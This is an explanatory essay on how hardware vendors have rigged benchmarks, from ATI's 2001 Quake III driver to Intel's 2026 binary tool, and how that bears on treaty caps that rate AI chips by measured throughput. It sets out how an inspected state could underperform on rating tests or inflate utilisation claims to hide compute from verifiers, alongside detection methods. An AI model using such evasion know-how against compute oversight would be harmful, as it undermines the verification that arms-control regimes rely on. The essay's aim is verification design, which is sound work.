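# Benchmark cheating by hardware vendors and what it means for rating AI chips by measured throughput

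## Throughput ratings and the incentive to score low

An AI accelerator is a computer chip designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in training and running a neural network. It holds thousands of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google's TPUs are another family. Developers of the most advanced AI systems need thousands of these chips, and very few factories can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). This makes chips an obvious thing to count if governments ever want to limit AI development by treaty.

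Counting AI chips is hard because they differ so much in speed. A treaty that allowed each state "100,000 chips" would treat a five-year-old GPU like the newest one, so a cap needs a common unit. One option is the chip's peak specification, which is the most operations per second it could perform in theory, calculated from its design. The other is a throughput rating, which is a score based on the work per second (throughput) the chip delivers when running agreed test programs.

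Makers of phones, chips and cars have all sold products that behaved differently when tested, usually to make them look better than they were. Under a cap on computing power the incentive is reversed, because a state would gain if its chips looked slower than they are.

### Peak specification and delivered throughput

A chip's peak specification is the number of its multiply-and-add circuits, times two because each circuit does a multiplication and an addition, times the number of clock ticks per second. For Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that is the usual standard for comparison, this comes to about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, a format called FP16.

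Real programs never reach the peak figure. The share of the peak that a program achieves is its utilisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of workload, the hardware and the implementation, and that about 50% is already common for AI training.

Much of the loss comes from waiting for data. Suppose a chip can do 990 trillion operations per second but can fetch only 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory. A program that does 10 operations on each byte it fetches will run at 30 trillion operations per second, about 3% of the peak, however many arithmetic circuits the chip has. To keep all the circuits busy, the program would need to do 330 operations per byte. An H100 can score very well when multiplying very large tables, because that work comes close to this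 ratio. The same chip can score very badly when running a chatbot that writes one word at a time for one user, because it has to read the whole model from memory for each word.

Measured throughput also depends on the software stack, the firmware, drivers, compilers and libraries through which a program uses a chip. The stack determines the order of the chip's calculations, which data it keeps in nearby memory and how several chips split a job. Power and cooling limit how fast a chip can run because, as Baker and colleagues explain, its operations per second rise in line with its clock speed while its power draw rises faster. Weather has a small effect too. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day. Some operators also choose to run below full throughput so that each user gets a quick reply.

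A throughput rating must also specify whether to count repeated calculations. During training, a chip often recalculates an intermediate result because fetching the stored copy from memory would take longer. Engineers call the measure that excludes these repeated operations "model FLOP utilization" and the higher one that includes them "hardware FLOP utilization". Without a rule on which to use, two honest laboratories could report different numbers for the same run.

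### Total Processing Performance and the H100-equivalent

The most detailed treaty text that needs a unit for chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research group that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if anybody builds it with present methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues call these limits their best guesses, to be revised before anyone signs.

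For the unit itself one has to turn to *Article II* of the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An H100-equivalent there is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, fixed at 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 does 495 trillion such steps per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The formula includes bit length because chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats. The count must also be "non-sparse", which excludes the speed-up some chips get by skipping zeros.

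Sixteen H100s therefore come to 253,440 TPP, or 15,840 TFLOP/s. (A single H100 also has a TPP of 15,840, but only because there are 16 bits and 16 chips.) *Article II* uses the phrase "aggregate effective computing capacity". The capacity of a cluster is the sum of its chips' TPP, which comes entirely from their design, so "effective" does not refer to delivered work. The definition rests on peak specification, although it does not use the word "peak".

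The case for measuring throughput instead is that chips with the same TPP can deliver different amounts of computing. Suppose two chips both have a TPP of 15,840, but one runs the usual training job at 50% utilisation while the other, with slower memory and a younger software stack, manages 25%. Under a cap in TPP, their owners may hold the same number of chips, but one gets half as much computing as the other. A state still building its own chip industry could fairly object to that. China is the obvious candidate. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms were trying to build their own "chip stack" and were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The argument is a natural one, but it has no prominent advocate. Baker and colleagues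 give the facts that support it but don't draw that conclusion, and their own scheme for checking how much computing a state has used starts from theoretical peak.

Software improvements are a good reason to keep rating chips by peak performance, even if nobody cheats. A chip with an immature compiler might honestly be rated at 0.6 H100-equivalents in January and deliver 0.8 by December, once its engineers fix the compiler. The state that owns it would then have a third more real capacity under an unchanged cap, without having done anything wrong. The verifier who checks that state's declarations could ask for a new test every few months, but would still have to work out whether a chip got faster because the software improved or because somebody had held it back in the first test.

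### Rules and negotiations up to December 2026

A search of news published up to 3 December 2026 found no agreement, in force or under negotiation, that rates chips by throughput. It would have missed any talks that neither side had made public.

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*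 (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

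The White House also has a voluntary accord with American AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the accord's latest milestones, which call for external auditors and internal controls on models but do not cover chips.

A unilateral American rule that does count computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a US Commerce Department licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the TPP of about 758 H100s. The American government and the MIRI researchers want very different things, but both use a number from the chip's design. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposals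 for international AI agreements, likewise describe thresholds in total operations, in operations per second or in TPP, and measured throughput remains only a proposed alternative.

### What a low score is worth

Suppose states nevertheless agreed on a cap in H100-equivalents and rated chips by measured throughput. A chip's rating r is its throughput on the test workloads divided by an H100's throughput on the same workloads. Let r_test be the rating the chip earns in the official test, r_true the rating its throughput in real use would justify, and C the cap.

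The inspected state, meaning the one whose chips the verifier is rating, may hold as many chips as fit under the cap at their tested rating:

number of chips = C / r_test

Each of those chips really delivers r_true, so:

true capacity = C × r_true / r_test

If the test is accurate, the two ratings cancel and the state has exactly C. If the chip scores below its real performance, the state exceeds the cap by a fraction (r_true − r_test) / r_test. The numerator is the rating gap, the difference between a chip's throughput in real use and in the rating test.

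If the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and a chip with a true rating of 0.8 scores 0.6 in the test, the state may hold 100,000 / 0.6 = 166,667 chips. In real use they deliver 166,667 × 0.8 = 133,333 H100-equivalents, which is 33% over the cap. An accurate test would have allowed 125,000 chips, so the low score let the state hold 41,667 more. All of the state's declarations could be correct, and a verifier who counted the chips would find exactly the number the treaty permits.

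Excess capacity grows faster than the share of a chip's speed that is hidden. Hiding a quarter of the speed, as in this example, yields a third more capacity, and hiding half doubles capacity. If the chip scored only 2% below its true rating, no more than the drift Meta saw over the course of a day, the state would gain about 2,040 H100-equivalents, more than a hundred times what the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored.

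The same arithmetic applies to small clusters. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could run 26 of the example chips with no inspectors on site, and their actual throughput would match nearly 21 H100s. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the limit above which the draft bans training runs, while nearly 21 need about a year and a half.

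Deliberate underperformance means scoring low on purpose in a rating test while performing better in real use. It does not require test detection, in which hardware or software recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For example, an engineer could install a poor compiler before the inspectors arrive.

A state could profit from seeming inefficient even if the treaty counted chips by peak specification. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which a verifier asks whether a state's declared work explains all the hours its chips were running. In one version the hours that a declared job explains are:

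chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

A declared training run of 10^24 FP16 operations on H100s accounts for about 561,000 chip-hours at 50% utilisation. If the state achieves 50% but persuades the verifier that its engineers only manage 25%, the same run accounts for about 1,122,000 chip-hours, and half of them are free for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the verifier assume high utilisation whatever the state claims. This prevents the cheating but causes false alarms about honest states whose engineers really do achieve low utilisation, so the report suggests offering those states technical help.

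A state gains from scoring low only if the cap limits how many chips it can own. A state that can obtain only 90,000 chips gains nothing from permission to own 166,667. It would also need money, buildings and electricity for the additional chips. The incentive is strongest for a state that has plenty of chips on order and wants to exceed its cap.

| Party | Score it wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor selling chips to customers | High | Buyers compare scores and pay for speed |
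| State under a cap on rated capacity | Low | Each chip uses up less of the cap |
| Vendor under an export threshold | Low enough to pass | The chip can go abroad without a licence |

The vendor in the last row needs a low score on whichever measure the rule uses. The current American controls use TPP, which a bad test result would not lower, so the vendor would have to change the chip. Vendors have deliberately slowed chips before, for both commercial and legal reasons. If a government switched the threshold to measured throughput, slower software might be enough.

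Some companies would have incentives to score both low and high. A chip maker that supplies a capped state and also sells the same model on the open market wants the verifier to measure 0.6 and its customers to measure 0.8. It has trouble maintaining both figures, because customers publish their measurements and the verifier can buy a chip and test it. A chip that only one government uses has no open-market customers to publish measurements.

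## Running the same test under another name

The simplest way to catch a device that behaves differently under test is to run a known benchmark, a standard program whose speed serves as a score, and then run an altered copy. The copy does the same work but has another name or differs in some other detail that should not matter. Without cheating, the two scores are the same, apart from the small variation between any two runs.

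Reviewers and benchmark publishers have run tests under other names since at least 2001, and have caught makers of graphics cards and phones this way, most recently in April 2026. These companies wanted high scores, so the known version ran faster than the disguised one. Testers would also catch a chip that slowed down when it recognised an official rating test, because it would run the disguised copy faster.

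### How the trick works and how to test for it

A phone's processor spends little of its time at full speed. A part of the system software called the governor raises the clock speed when work arrives and lowers it again to save battery and limit heat. To boost benchmark scores, the phone maker adds a list of benchmark apps to the system, identified by package name, the text label that every Android app carries. When an app whose package name is on the list starts, the system tells the governor to run every processor core at top speed, or it raises the temperature at which the chip starts to slow itself down.

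Disguising a benchmark is just as simple. According to the account MacSurfer reproduces, the news site Ars Technica took apart Geekbench 3 in 2013, changed only the package name and reassembled it as "Stealthbench". Benchmark publishers can go further by building a private copy that no manufacturer has seen.

The two scores may differ by only a few per cent, so the tester has to keep everything else the same. A phone still warm from the first run may slow down in the second, so it needs to cool in between, and alternating the two versions several times is better still. The battery should be at a similar level, and the phone should be on its charger in both runs or in neither. Both runs should use the same physical device, operating system and drivers, because a system update alone can introduce the cheating. According to Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014), certain Samsung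 and Sony devices boosted Geekbench scores from Android 4.3 onwards but not under earlier versions.

The renamed test must also be otherwise identical to the original, or the difference in scores won't measure the effect of detection alone. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, a survey for the hardware site AnandTech, compared two editions of a benchmark called AndEBench. The newer edition included the older one's workload under a different package name, so it could run that workload without being recognized by the old name. Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 scored 4.4% higher on the old edition. But phone makers had tuned the compilation of the old edition for speed, while the benchmark's developers had built the new one for compatibility, so part of the 4.4% came from compilation rather than detection.

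The result of the experiment is a single percentage:

boost = (score on the known version / score on the disguised version) − 1

If the boost is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, and only the name changed, then the device reacted to the name. To call this cheating, one also needs to know what the device did once it had recognised the program. John Carmack, lead programmer of *Quake III Arena*, pointed out in a note reproduced in Slashdot's *Carmack On ATI's Driver Modifications* (2001) that graphics drivers sometimes have to identify a program by name to work around its bugs. A driver might also look up the name to apply the user's chosen settings for that program.

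### ATI and *Quake III* (2001)

Hardware reviewers relied on the popular shooting game *Quake III Arena* more than any other program to compare graphics cards. In October 2001 the review site HardOCP suspected that the driver for ATI's new Radeon 8500 card gave the game special treatment. HardOCP changed the game's name to "Quack" in its code and ran it again. The renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same machine, operating system and drivers, according to a summary on Slashdot (2001), but it looked better.

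Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500* reported that ATI's driver identified *Quake III* and then changed how it handled mip maps, which raised the frame rate and visibly degraded the image. Mip maps are copies of a texture, or surface pattern, stored in several sizes so that a game can use a small, coarse one for a distant wall. Smaller textures reduce the data a graphics card has to move, and moving data often limits its speed.

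The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that a graphics card consists of its hardware and driver together and that buyers should judge the combination. It found the loss of quality hard to see without enlarging a screenshot to 400%, and noted that ATI had not given reviewers a special driver, so anybody who bought the card and played *Quake III* got the same extra speed. This is a better defence than most phone makers have had since, because people did play *Quake III* but don't buy phones to run Geekbench.

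An optimization for *Quake III* alone doesn't help a buyer who wants to play other games, though. Reviewers used *Quake III* to estimate how a card would run similar games, which got no such boost. Carmack wrote that "making any automatic optimization based on a benchmark name is wrong", because a benchmark is supposed to show how a whole class of programs will run.

ATI replaced the driver within about three weeks. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that the card now produced the same image as Nvidia's competing GeForce3 and that the two were within 4% of each other in speed. ATI said its remaining improvements worked in every game built on the *Quake III* engine, and *Wolfenstein*, one of those games, did run faster. ATI's engineers had evidently sped up the card for a whole family of games without checking the games' names.

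### Nvidia and 3DMark03 (2003)

3DMark is a synthetic benchmark, a set of game-like scenes made only to measure graphics hardware. In 2003 its publisher was the Finnish company Futuremark. Members of Futuremark's testing programme had a developer's version with a free camera. When they steered it off the normal path on Nvidia cards, they saw the sky end abruptly just outside the normal view, and stars smeared across outer space.

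Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), published in May, lists eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers recognised the benchmark, none of which relied on the program's name. The drivers recognised the loading screen in one case and particular shaders in the others. Shaders are small programs that tell the graphics chip where to place points and how to colour pixels.

Once the driver found a match, it cut out work. In one scene it added invisible walls, called clipping planes, just beyond what the standard camera could see, so that the chip never drew the sky behind them. It also replaced that scene's water shader with one of Nvidia's own that needed less computation, which more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems. The water looked similar but not identical.

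Renaming the program would therefore have exposed nothing, so Futuremark had to disguise the shaders. Swapping two registers, the slots where a chip keeps intermediate numbers, was usually enough. The shader still did the same calculations with the same amount of work, but its text no longer matched the text the driver checked for. Futuremark said it carefully checked that its changes affected neither the picture nor the speed.

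Nvidia's GeForceFX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 on the original benchmark and 4,679 on the altered one. Futuremark called this a 24.1% drop, but 24.1% is the boost as defined above, the amount by which the original score exceeded the altered one. Measured from the original score, the drop was 19.4%. Comparisons between cases depend on which score is the denominator, so a rating agreement would have to specify it in advance.

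ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro, a competing card used as a control, lost only 1.9%, which was within Futuremark's 3% margin of error. But almost all of that loss came from one of the four game scenes, where the result differed by 8.2%, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had recognised that scene too. Comparing only total scores can miss a boost that affects one part of a test.

In June, after what the two companies described as detailed discussions, Futuremark withdrew its accusation of cheating in a joint statement with Nvidia and called Nvidia's driver design an application-specific optimisation (The Register, 2003). The measurements did not change, and some of the eight mechanisms are hard to describe as optimisations of anything but the score. For example, placing clipping planes just outside a fixed camera path saves work only if the camera never leaves that path. A real game could not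 use this technique, because the player decides where to look.

The practice continued after the audit. Futuremark had released the altered benchmark as a public update but admitted that new drivers might recognise that version too. Later tests in 3DCenter's *ATi & nVidia in driver "optimizations" race* found application-specific optimisation for 3DMark03, the older 3DMark2001 and the game *Unreal Tournament 2003*.

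### Samsung and the Android phone makers (2013)

In July 2013 a member of the Beyond3D forum, AndreiF7, noticed that one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 behaved oddly in benchmarks, and AnandTech investigated. *Samsung's Galaxy S4 features a "BenchmarkBooster"* (Tyson, 2013) reports that the phone's graphics processor never ran faster than 480 MHz in even the most demanding games but reached 533 MHz, 11% higher, in certain popular benchmarks. The phone also switched its main processor straight to top speed when one of those benchmarks started. A list of names inside a system app, in a section labelled "BenchmarkBooster", triggered the higher speeds.

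Samsung denied any intent to mislead. It said that 533 MHz was the phone's normal maximum, and that the phone lowered this to 480 MHz for certain games that might overload it during long sessions. By Samsung's account, benchmarks were among the many full-screen apps allowed to run at full speed.

If Samsung were right, the phone would have needed a list of risky games rather than benchmarks, and a demanding program that was neither a listed benchmark nor a risky game should have run at the maximum speed. But Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Accused of Inflating Galaxy S4 Benchmarks* quotes AnandTech's report that only the listed benchmarks could reach that speed. Engadget's *Samsung caught boosting benchmark performance numbers on Exynos devices (updated)* (2013) pointed out that Samsung's first statement also left the "BenchmarkBooster" label unexplained.

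Samsung's next large phone, the Galaxy Note 3, did the same thing to its main processor. Ars Technica reporter Ron Amadeo watched the processor while running Geekbench and then Stealthbench, the same test under another name. In Geekbench all the cores stayed on, locked at 2.3 GHz, while in Stealthbench they idled and changed speed as they did in any other app. Pixel Envy's *Note 3's Benchmarking "Adjustments" Inflate Scores*, a blog post that quotes his findings, contrasts Samsung's mode, which responded only to benchmarks, with Intel's Turbo Boost, which temporarily speeds up a computer's processor for any program that needs it.

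Ars Technica put the gain at about 20%, according to MacRumors. Shimpi and Klug measured much less on the same phone with other benchmarks:

| Test on the Galaxy Note 3 | Known version | Disguised version | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndEBench (processor) | 16,802 | 16,093 | 4.4% |
| Basemark X, on screen (graphics) | 16.036 frames/s | 15.525 frames/s | 3.3% |
| Basemark X, off screen (graphics) | 13.528 frames/s | 12.294 frames/s | 10% |

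The figures can all be right. Shimpi and Klug explain that the phone gave benchmarks no higher clock speed than other apps could reach, but skipped the gradual climb to that speed. This can greatly help a test that keeps stopping and starting, but does little for a long, steady one. Shimpi and Klug expected a difference of about 3% in the off-screen test and could not explain the 10% they found.

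Of the 13 phones and tablets in Shimpi and Klug's table, eight raised their processor speed when they recognised at least one benchmark. These came from Samsung, HTC, LG and ASUS, and all eight recognised AnTuTu, a popular general test. The other five, two from Motorola, two from Google's Nexus line and one from Nvidia, did not raise their speed for any of the benchmarks. Nearly every company with a flagship phone in the table had tuned it for another test, Vellamo, so none of them gained much advantage over the others.

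The lists changed over time. The Galaxy S4 recognised three of the seven benchmarks in the table, and the Note 3 recognised six, with Geekbench 3 among the additions. By March 2014 Geekbench's publisher had found the S4 boosting that test too, presumably because the update to Android 4.3 had extended the older phone's list. The publisher had built a detector into the benchmark that sent a report with each uploaded score, and thousands of these reports identified ten Samsung and Sony models.

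Futuremark's rules prohibited devices from detecting 3DMark and then changing their behaviour. The company removed the Note 3, the Galaxy Note 10.1 tablet, the HTC One and the HTC One mini from its public ranking. Buyers of the Galaxy S4 also brought a class action against Samsung in California. Samsung settled in 2019 for a reported $13.4 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Most of that sum was the estimated value of a promise not to cheat in this way for three years, and owners could claim up to $10 each.

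### Huawei, Honor and MediaTek (2014–2020)

Huawei was caught cheating twice. In 2014 Futuremark disqualified its Ascend P7 phone, which turned on all its cores and ran them at high speed for longer when it detected a benchmark by name. *Huawei Ascend P7 Disqualified by FutureMark for Cheating 3DMark Benchmark Tests* reports that the gain was up to 28% and that the industry made little fuss.

Four years later AnandTech reported that newer phones from Huawei and its sister brand Honor drew far more power in well-known graphics tests than in disguised versions of the same tests. UL, the American testing company that had bought Futuremark, then ran public and private copies of 3DMark on several models and found that the public copy scored up to 47% higher. In September 2018 UL removed the Huawei P20, P20 Pro and Nova 3 and the Honor Play from its rankings.

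Huawei said that its software used artificial intelligence to match the hardware to each task, and that the software switched to a "Performance Mode" when it recognised a benchmark. It then promised to let users turn this mode on themselves. That met one objection, because other programs could then use the speed shown in the test. But the promise did not explain why the phone had kept that speed for benchmarks until reviewers noticed.

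MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, designs chips for many phone brands. In April 2020 AnandTech noticed that an Oppo phone with an older MediaTek chip beat a phone with a newer and supposedly faster one in PCMark, a UL benchmark of everyday tasks. The older chip's advantage disappeared on a disguised copy of PCMark. The Oppo phone scored about 30% higher overall on the public version than on the copy, and up to 75% higher in one writing test. AnandTech then found a file in the phone's firmware that listed benchmarks by name and assigned them a "Sports Mode", and found similar files on MediaTek phones from several other brands.

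MediaTek replied that showing a chip's full capability in a benchmark was normal practice in the industry. That may have been true, but buyers of these phones could not get the same speed in a writing app that was not on the list. MediaTek's involvement also matters for AI accelerators, because the company that designs an accelerator usually writes most of its software stack. A cheat in that software would reach every data centre that installed it, even where the operators didn't know about it.

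### REDMAGIC and the performance-mode defence (2026)

The latest case closely resembles the 2013 one. In March 2026 a Japanese-language YouTube channel, Saityo, showed that the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone from the Chinese company Nubia, scored much higher in 3DMark than in a disguised copy of the benchmark. UL obtained the phones and repeated the test using its own private version. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports that the phones scored up to 24% higher in the public version. UL removed the 11 Pro and 11 Pro+ from its rankings, and the phone's page now shows it as delisted in four 3DMark tests. Some reports also named the realme GT7 Pro as an earlier case.

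Nubia first responded that the phone assesses each app's load in real time and gives demanding apps more power, according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). But the private copy put the same load on the phone as the public one, so both would have run equally fast if the load had set the speed.

Two days later Nubia offered a better argument. It said the phone has a fan and liquid cooling, and any owner can turn on "Diablo Mode" to get the same speed in any demanding program, so the benchmark showed what the hardware could do. In *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026), Android Authority conceded that the performance was real.

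UL's rules allow optional performance modes if they are off by default and run in a benchmark only when the phone's owner has selected them. The REDMAGIC phones automatically turned on something resembling Diablo Mode whenever they recognised 3DMark, and UL found no way to turn it off. Reviewers therefore could not measure the phones' normal speed with the public app.

The mode was also hard to sustain. Saityo's phone reached 55°C in the standard stress test, 15 degrees hotter than with the disguised copy, and apparently could not finish the test. Android Authority's phone had reached 56°C the previous year but finished. UL measured more than 50°C on parts of the surface and advised owners not to run its stress tests on these models.

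All of these companies defended their scores as speeds their hardware could really reach. A state accused of scoring low could make the same defence, saying that its accelerators had run in an efficiency mode, which operators do use to save electricity. The test that Nubia failed would apply there too. If the load or the operator had triggered the mode, it would affect a disguised copy of the workload as much as the official one.

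Delisting has not stopped the practice in more than a decade. A delisted company loses its place in one ranking, and only after somebody has caught it. The threat would be even weaker for an inspected state, which is not using the score to sell anything. A verifier could, however, remove the benefit by running both the official test and a disguised copy of it, then recording the higher score. If a chip scores 0.6 H100-equivalents on the official test and 0.8 on the disguised one, the verifier records 0.8, and the state gains nothing from slowing the official test.

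### What a disguised copy misses

Renaming a benchmark defeats only devices that identify it by name. Futuremark could defeat Nvidia's driver because it knew or guessed that the driver was matching the text of the benchmark's shaders. The test exposes detection only if the tester happens to change the detail the device uses to recognize the benchmark. If the two scores agree, the tester has ruled out only detection by the changed detail.

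ATI's Radeon X800, released in 2004, detected a test by its textures, so renaming the test had no effect. Graphics cards are supposed to blend neighbouring mip maps so that the player sees no sudden change in sharpness. Reviewers check this by colouring each mip map differently and looking at how the colours merge. According to Tom's Hardware's *ATI's Optimized Texture Filtering Called Into Question*, ATI's driver analysed textures as a game loaded them. It fully blended the coloured ones, so the reviewers' check missed the shortcut it took with ordinary textures, which reduced the average number of samples from eight to about six.

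Reviewers found this out by timing the X800. Switching on coloured mip maps in the *Quake III* engine should not affect speed, because a card should do the same work whatever the colours are. Nvidia's competing card ran at the same speed with or without them, but the X800 slowed down when they were on. The reviewers were still comparing two versions of the same work, but they had to change the data instead of the name.

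Shimpi and Klug predicted in 2013 that phone makers would switch from identifying benchmarks by app name to recognising their code or behaviour. Later phone cases suggest that most did not need to, since a list of names was still enough to raise a score in 2026. A state with a large cluster at stake would have more reason to develop the harder methods.

For an AI accelerator, the equivalent of swapping two registers might be to reorder the rows and columns in a neural network's tables of numbers in a way that keeps the answers and the amount of arithmetic the same. This would defeat software that recognizes the test by particular numbers, but not software that recognizes it by the sequence of table sizes. That sequence is part of the work the test is meant to measure, so a tester who changed it could not tell whether a change in speed came from detection or from the different workload.

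A chip's software might also respond to the circumstances of the test rather than to the program. It could check whether the machine had lost its network connection, whether the job had started from an unfamiliar account, or whether the date matched an announced inspection. The official workload and its disguised copy would then both run slowly, because they would run in the same circumstances.

The same goes for an operator who installs a poor compiler before the inspectors arrive. The official test and the disguised copy both score 0.6, so comparing them gives no reason to suspect that the chip will run at 0.8 after the inspectors leave.

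## Inspecting the compiler, the binary and the firmware

A tester who suspects a poor compiler has to examine the software that ran on the chip.

A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C++ into a binary, a file of the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. The same program can be compiled into many different binaries, which give the same answers at very different speeds. Suppose a program has to add 1 to each of 800 numbers. A simple translation uses 800 scalar instructions, each of which works on one value. Many processors also have vector instructions, which do the same operation on several values at once, and a better translation might need only 100 of those. The clock runs at the same speed in both cases, so monitoring clock speed, the method that caught Samsung, would show nothing unusual.

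A compiler that does this for every program is a good compiler. But its engineers can also study a famous benchmark and add a transformation that works only on that benchmark. For instance, they might know that the benchmark's input file makes the program look up the same few items repeatedly, and have the compiler arrange the data around those items, which would not help people with other files.

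Investigators can look for such tricks by using a disassembler to turn the binary back into readable instructions, then reading them. They can also run the program in an emulator, software that imitates a processor, and count the instructions it executes. Intel's Software Development Emulator gives exact counts and can imitate features that the tester's chip lacks, according to Chips and Cheese's *Evaluating Geekbench 6*.

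### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler (2024)

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit body whose benchmarks are a common standard for servers. Its CPU 2017 collection has 43 programs in four suites, which SPEC distributes as source code. Whoever runs the test chooses the compiler and its settings, so a score measures the processor and the compiler together.

One of the programs, xalancbmk, converts XML documents (text files of labelled data) into web pages and other formats. SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r* describes it as a modified version of Xalan-C++, a program from IBM and the Apache foundation. People use Xalan for real work, so a compiler that makes it faster is not suspicious in itself.

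In 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had sped up the xalancbmk benchmark by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with "narrow applicability". The ruling appears as a note on each affected result, such as one that SPEC (2023) published for an xFusion server. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database "for historical reference". The note does not describe the transformation or explain how SPEC discovered it.

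The server news site ServeTheHome first reported the problem in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* soon raised the count to more than 2,600 and traced the problem to versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of the compiler. Most of the servers had Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, though xFusion's had an older chip on sale since 2021. Every published result must list the compiler version, its settings, the memory and the firmware, so anybody could identify the results affected by the ruling, even a year or two after the tests.

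Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Phoronix, reported that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That sounds modest, but the overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests, the tenth root of their product. If the other nine tests did not change, the gain in xalancbmk alone must have been:

1.09^10 ≈ 2.37

A 9% gain in the overall score would mean the compiler made xalancbmk alone run more than twice as fast. The xFusion server scored 604 on xalancbmk and 385 overall. If it got the full 9%, its scores without the gain would have been about 255 and 353. Its three xalancbmk runs scored 604, 606 and 602, so repeating the test would not have shown that anything was wrong.

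The effect also shows up between similar servers. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an HPE server with two 60-core Sapphire Rapids chips, tested with the old compiler, to a Dell server with two 60-core chips of the next generation, tested with a version that no longer had the optimisation. The processor cores are nearly identical in design, but the newer chip has a higher clock speed. The Dell server scored higher on nine of the ten tests and clearly lower on xalancbmk. This is good evidence, but the two servers differed in more than their compilers. Running both compiler versions on one machine would have isolated the effect.

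Companies such as HPE, Dell and xFusion ran these tests with a compiler supplied by Intel, and may well not have known what the compiler did. SPEC's rules assume that testers are honest, and it employs no independent auditors, but even honest testers cannot disclose compiler behavior they do not know about.

SPEC's finding mentions the dataset as well as the code, which suggests also testing the compiler on other inputs. *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark* describes a script by University of Alberta researchers that generates random XML files of any length for this program. The compiler's gain will shrink on these files if it depends on knowing SPEC's own input, but not if the compiler simply translates Xalan better than its rivals do.

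### Intel's Binary Optimization Tool (2026)

Geekbench users receive a finished binary, so they cannot choose the compiler. In March 2026 Intel released the Intel Binary Optimization Tool (BOT), which replaces some of a program's instructions with faster ones after the operating system loads the program and before the processor runs it. At launch Intel (2026) listed twelve games that the tool could speed up, plus Geekbench, which it marked as a "Proof of Concept".

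Geekbench's publisher, Primate Labs, objected within days. It said the tool raised scores on some individual tests by up to 40% and overall scores by up to 8%. Primate Labs could not yet tell whether a given result came from a computer with the tool switched on, so it labeled every Geekbench 6 result from processors that supported the tool as possibly invalid, including results from owners who had never installed it.

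About a week later Primate Labs published a study of the tool's effects. The company ran Geekbench 6.3 on a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 9 386H processor and found an overall gain of 5.5%. Several tests did not speed up, while object removal (erasing something from a photograph) gained 24.6% and HDR processing (merging photographs taken at different exposures) gained 28.5%. To find out why, the company ran the HDR test 100 times under Intel's emulator and counted instructions. The overall scores below come from Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel's Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores*, and the instruction counts from Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT*.

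| Measure | Tool off | Tool on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, one core | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
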